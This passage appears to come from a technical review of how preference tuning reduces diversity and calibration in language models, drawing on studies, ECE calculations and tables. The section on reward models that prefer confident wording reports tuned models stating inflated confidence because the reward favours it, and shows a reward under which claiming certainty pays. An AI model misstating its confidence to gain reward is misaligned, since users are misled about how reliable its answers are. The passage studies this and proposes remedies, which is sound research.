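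*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes only the choice of training pairs. Its method, DivPO, takes the most unusual of the good responses as the chosen one and the most typical of the poor responses as the rejected one. It then applies the ordinary DPO loss with β = 0.1. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was prompted for random personas, more than 10% of them were named Astrid. DivPO spread the names much more evenly, and persona attributes were up to 45.6% more diverse than with online DPO.

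*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a method that assigns the model a numbered role in the prompt ("role 1", "role 2" and so on). During training, a response earns a diversity reward if it is good enough and differs from those of the other roles. MoDA scored 0.482 on embedding-based diversity, against 0.274 for the strongest DivPO baseline. But the samples come from different prompts, so part of MoDA's score reflects across-input diversity, and the model may still give nearly the same answer each time it is given the same role.

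The success of these methods doesn't show what caused the loss of diversity, because a reward for unusual answers would help under all three explanations. It would widen a target distribution that large reward gaps had made too narrow, raise the probability of answers that training was about to lose by chance, and push a mode-seeking policy towards peaks it had missed. DivPO provides some evidence against blaming the reverse KL alone, because it keeps DPO's loss function and β and still produced more varied personas than the model it started from.

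## Why calibration worsens after RLHF

The reverse-KL explanation is meant to explain the loss of calibration as well as diversity. It assumes that a policy that is too narrow is also overconfident. Whether that is true depends on the kind of confidence, and a language model has at least two.

### Probability and stated confidence

One kind of confidence is the probability the model assigns to an answer. On a multiple-choice question, the confidence in "B" is the probability of that letter divided by the total probability of all the available letters. Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Paris" and "It's Paris". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) samples several answers to each question, groups those that mean the same thing, and uses the fraction of answers in the largest group as the model's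 confidence.

The other kind is stated confidence, where the model writes something like "Confidence: 9" after its answer. This number is part of the output, so a reward can change it like any other text. A model can put 99% of its probability on one answer and then write that it is 60% sure.

Expected calibration error (ECE) applies to both. With $N$ answers sorted into confidence bins $B_m$, it is

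$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\right|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it is 95% confident and gets 45 right (75%). On the other 40 it is 65% confident and gets 22 right (55%). The gaps are 0.20 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16. Because the model is overconfident in both bins, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, 0.83 − 0.67. For a model that is overconfident in every bin, we can therefore estimate average confidence by adding its published ECE to its published accuracy.

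If the model gave the same answers but assigned 67% confidence to each, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would no longer help identify the mistakes. Many papers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

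### Early evidence

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Their RLHF model looked badly calibrated, but a single temperature adjustment largely fixed this. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) plotted the model's confidence against its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and the two matched closely before post-training but not after. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this report as evidence that calibration can worsen even when accuracy improves. OpenAI's plots compare only the start and end of post-training, so they can't show which stage made calibration worse.

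*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that the confidence RLHF models state when asked is usually better calibrated than their probabilities. The models therefore retain some information about their own reliability, even though RLHF has made their probabilities less well calibrated.

### Measurements by training stage

The loss of calibration is large in recent open models. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven base models with their official instruction-tuned versions on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. The ECE rose in all seven. For Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 0.04 to 0.48, while accuracy barely changed (49.4% to 47.8%). If the tuned model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 96%. The official versions went through several training stages, so this comparison doesn't isolate RLHF either.

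In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Tulu 3 8B on 22,267 factual questions at successive stages of its training. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The fourth column is calculated from their figures.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Errors among confident answers | First-token entropy |
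|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% | 3.63 |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% | 1.94 |

Confident answers became less reliable at every stage, beginning with SFT, which minimises a forward KL. The last row does not by itself prove miscalibration. A three-token answer that just reaches the threshold has a total probability of 0.95³, or 0.86, so a calibrated model would get 14% of such answers wrong. The trend across stages is therefore more informative than the level in that row. None of these stages is RLHF with a learned reward model.

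Part of the increase in confident errors comes from the chat template. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors as a base model, 864 once tuned and given a bare prompt, and 1,630 once tuned and given the template. The template thus accounts for about half of the increase in Mistral-7B, and by the same calculation for two thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama-3-8B. The paper attributes most of the increase to changes in the weights, but these shares suggest otherwise. Its exact figures deserve some caution, because its overall and per-dataset accuracies conflict for the same models.

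*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods in a more controlled way, by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on identical data with SFT, GRPO and DPO. It found that SFT gave well-calibrated confidence, while GRPO and DPO made calibration worse. However, the DPO pairs were artificial. For open questions, the rejected answer was an empty string, which gives the model no information about which answers are likely to be wrong.

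### What each explanation predicts

Pretraining produces calibrated probabilities because its loss penalises misplaced confidence. If a model is 70% confident on a set of two-option questions but right on only 60%, its average loss is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. This predicts good calibration when a base model can tell in advance which answer it will probably give, and their experiments support this. It also predicts that calibration can fail when the model reasons at length before answering, which they observed even in base models.

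A reward for correct answers, by contrast, favours a badly calibrated model. On the same questions, a model that samples its answers 60/40 is right 52% of the time, while one that puts all its probability on the likelier answer is right 60% of the time.

Suppose a calibrated reference model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three answers to a question. The table shows the optimal policy under different rewards, before and after dividing its log-probabilities by a temperature $T$ and renormalising.

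| What the reward favours | Optimal policy | After the temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Typical answers, enough to cube the reference probabilities | 0.89, 0.11, 0.004 | T = 3: 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| The second answer, by 0.1 at β = 0.05 | 0.21, 0.76, 0.03 | T = 3: 0.32, 0.50, 0.18 |
| Correct answers, β = 0.1 | 0.975, 0.024, 0.001 | T = 5: 0.58, 0.28, 0.15 |
| Correct answers, no penalty | 1, 0, 0 | No temperature helps |

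If judges favour typical text, the target distribution is a power of the reference distribution, and a single temperature restores the original probabilities exactly. No temperature can do this when the reward favours a particular answer, because the reward adds a constant to that answer's log-odds and temperature can only multiply log-odds. If the reward moves the reference model's second most likely answer to the top, that answer stays there at any temperature.

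When a calibrated model is rewarded for correct answers, an answer with probability $p$ has expected reward $p$, so the target under the KL penalty is proportional to $p \exp(p/\beta)$. Without the penalty, all the probability would go to the most likely answer, but with it, a single temperature can nearly restore calibration. On two-option questions at β = 0.1, a temperature of 5 gives probabilities of 62%, 88% and 95% where the correct values are 60%, 90% and 99%.

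If adjusting the temperature restores calibration, we therefore can't tell whether the miscalibration came from a bias towards typical text or from a reward for correctness combined with a KL penalty. A failure to restore calibration is more informative, because it suggests that the reward favoured particular answers, that the KL penalty was negligible, or that the reference model was already miscalibrated.

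Mode-seeking adds little to these predictions for multiple-choice questions, because a model can assign any probabilities to the four answer letters and so can match its target.

If optimisation dynamics are responsible, confidence should keep growing after accuracy has stopped improving. A ten-epoch DPO run on Mistral-7B in *The Alignment Paradox* fits this prediction. Between the first and last epochs, the ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410 and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence rose from 76% to 84%. The paper also reports a version of DPO that stops pushing a pair of answers apart once their margin reaches a cap. The cap kept accuracy at 47.6% and left 31% fewer confident errors. But the ECE ended at 0.363, which again implies an average confidence of 84%, so the cap apparently didn't make the model less confident on average.

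### The temperature test on tuned models

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compares fitting one temperature to each of four tuned models with the paper's own method, calibration-aware fine-tuning. The researchers trained on 3,000 multiple-choice questions and tested on similar questions and on ARC-Challenge, a separate set of school science questions. The table gives the ECE.

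| Model | Similar questions: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

A single temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error on similar questions. On ARC-Challenge, it removed 74% for Vicuna but only 12% for Olmo 2. If the target were exactly a power of a calibrated reference, a single temperature should remove nearly all of the error on both sets, so that account explains at most part of the damage. The repair was also less complete than the one Kadavath and colleagues described.

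The experiment is weaker evidence about RLHF than it seems. Xiao, Hou and colleagues label Vicuna an RLHF model, but their appendix describes only fine-tuning on about 125,000 user-shared conversations. The other three models were trained with DPO. If Vicuna had no preference training, its ECE of 0.142 is another sign that SFT alone can leave a model overconfident.

They blame preference collapse, which they argue carries over from pairs of answers to the letters of a multiple-choice question. Their remedy is consistent with that explanation but doesn't favor it over others. In its basic form, the remedy is ordinary next-token training on the correct letter, and adding an explicit calibration term made little difference. The next-token loss rewards accurate probabilities, so it should reduce overconfidence whatever the cause.

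Accuracy rose slightly, and GPT-4 as judge preferred the fine-tuned models' responses to the originals' between 46% and 62% of the time. Poor calibration therefore doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of preference tuning. When the researchers also trained on the text of the questions, accuracy on similar questions rose by 17 to 23 points, but the ECE was higher than with the basic form, at 0.05 to 0.10. They argue that perfect calibration becomes impossible above some level of accuracy. This can't be a general limit for the usual ECE, because any model could get an ECE of zero by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as in the 67% example.

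### Reward models that prefer confident wording

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang et al., 2024) provides the most direct evidence from RLHF itself. Models rated their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering common-sense questions. SFT models used a wide range of scores, while the versions trained further with PPO or DPO mostly gave high ones.

To find out why calibration worsens, researchers tested reward models on pairs of identical responses, adding a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. The models consistently gave a higher reward to the response with the high confidence score, even when judges had originally rejected that response. At β = 0.05, a reward gap of 0.2 in favor of a confident statement multiplies its odds over a cautious one by about 55 in the RLHF target, whether or not the answer is right.

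They then changed the reward in two ways. One method fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high scores on chosen responses and low scores on rejected ones. The other keeps the reward model and computes the reward as

$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the reward for the response without its confidence score, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of such rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A response that scores 1 above average gains 0.8 for stating 90% confidence, and one that scores 1 below average loses 0.8.

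Ordinary PPO had a higher ECE and a lower AUROC than SFT, and both new methods improved on PPO in Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. On GSM8K, the first method cut Llama3-8B's ECE by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7. A control run that used the same confidence prompts with the original reward model was less well calibrated than either method, so the reward is a more likely cause of the miscalibration than the prompts or the KL penalty. Rescaling the stated scores while keeping their order can't change AUROC, so PPO's lower AUROC shows that it made the scores less informative, in addition to making them too high.

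The second method still doesn't reward the model for stating its confidence honestly. If a response has a 60% chance of scoring 1 above average and a 40% chance of scoring 1 below, the expected bonus is $0.4(s - 0.5)$, which is highest at $s = 1$. The best policy is therefore to claim certainty whenever an answer is probably better than average.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use a reward that is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. Their experiments are RLVR without a KL penalty, not RLHF. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$, and receives

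$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The second term is the Brier score, the squared error of the stated confidence. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to $q$ is $2(p - q)$, so the best confidence to state is $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer to make its confidence easier to judge.

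Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. If a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an answer that is certainly wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0, while an answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, earns −0.31 on average.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs to give the model reason to be unsure. The last two columns show averages across six other datasets.

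| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training for correctness alone lowered ECE on HotpotQA only because more answers were right. Accuracy and ECE on that dataset add up to 1.00, which means the model was stating about 100% confidence every time. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose. The training used no KL penalty, so a KL penalty could not have caused this rise.

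The same model's answer-token probabilities had an ECE of 0.36, almost as bad as that of its stated confidence, but an AUROC of 0.72. They were far too high but still distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The stated confidence had lost that information, and the Brier term restored it while reducing accuracy by less than one point.

These results are consistent with the prediction that models become overconfident when the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. It is less certain that the remedy would work for RLHF, because the remedy requires checking answers for correctness, and many chatbot prompts have no correct answer.

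Rewarding a model for agreeing with the user has so far shown no clear effect on calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on such a reward for two epochs. The trained model's ECE was only 0.006 higher than the base model's, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Do diversity and calibration fall together?

If one cause produced the losses of both diversity and calibration, they should appear at the same training stages and respond to the same remedies. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports finding no earlier work on how lexical diversity relates to stated confidence or calibration, so most of this comparison has to draw on separate studies of each.

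Hu and colleagues measured both losses in models made by averaging the weights of a base model and its tuned version in varying proportions. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, a Llama-3.1-8B blend with 70% weight on the tuned model had an ECE of 0.065, against 0.320 for the fully tuned model, and was more accurate than either the base or the tuned model. Blends of Gemma-3-12B gave a better balance of diversity and usefulness on open-ended prompts. Slocum and colleagues report that weighting entropy more heavily improved both the diversity and the calibration of their models. These results are consistent with a common cause, but averaging weights partly undoes everything that post-training changed, so it would reduce both losses even if their causes were unrelated.

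The timing of the losses fits a single cause less well. In the Tulu 3 lineage, *The Alignment Tax* (2026) finds that SFT preserved the diversity of answers and DPO caused the collapse, but confident errors had already risen fourfold at SFT. This comparison is loose because the two findings come from different papers, which used different questions. In Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues found the largest loss of diversity at SFT, but they did not measure calibration.

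Raising the temperature also affects the two losses differently. If both came from raising the reference distribution to a power, a higher temperature should largely restore both. It does correct much of the calibration error on multiple-choice questions. For longer outputs, *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 14 models did not reliably rank valid next tokens above invalid ones, so a setting that admits more valid tokens also admits errors. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026), sampling from a 3-billion-parameter model at a temperature of 1.5 recovered some diversity, but the loss of quality outweighed the gain from voting over more varied answers.

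No published study seems to have measured both diversity and calibration before and after RLHF with a learned reward while varying the KL penalty or the reward. Wang and colleagues came closest with DPO, where calibration error rose less at larger β, but they didn't report diversity at those values. Kirk and colleagues measured only diversity when they compared SFT with RLHF, and Leng and colleagues measured only calibration. To test whether a reward that repairs stated confidence also changes diversity, one could compare the diversity of 16 answers per prompt from Leng and colleagues' SFT model, their ordinary PPO model and the two with corrected rewards.
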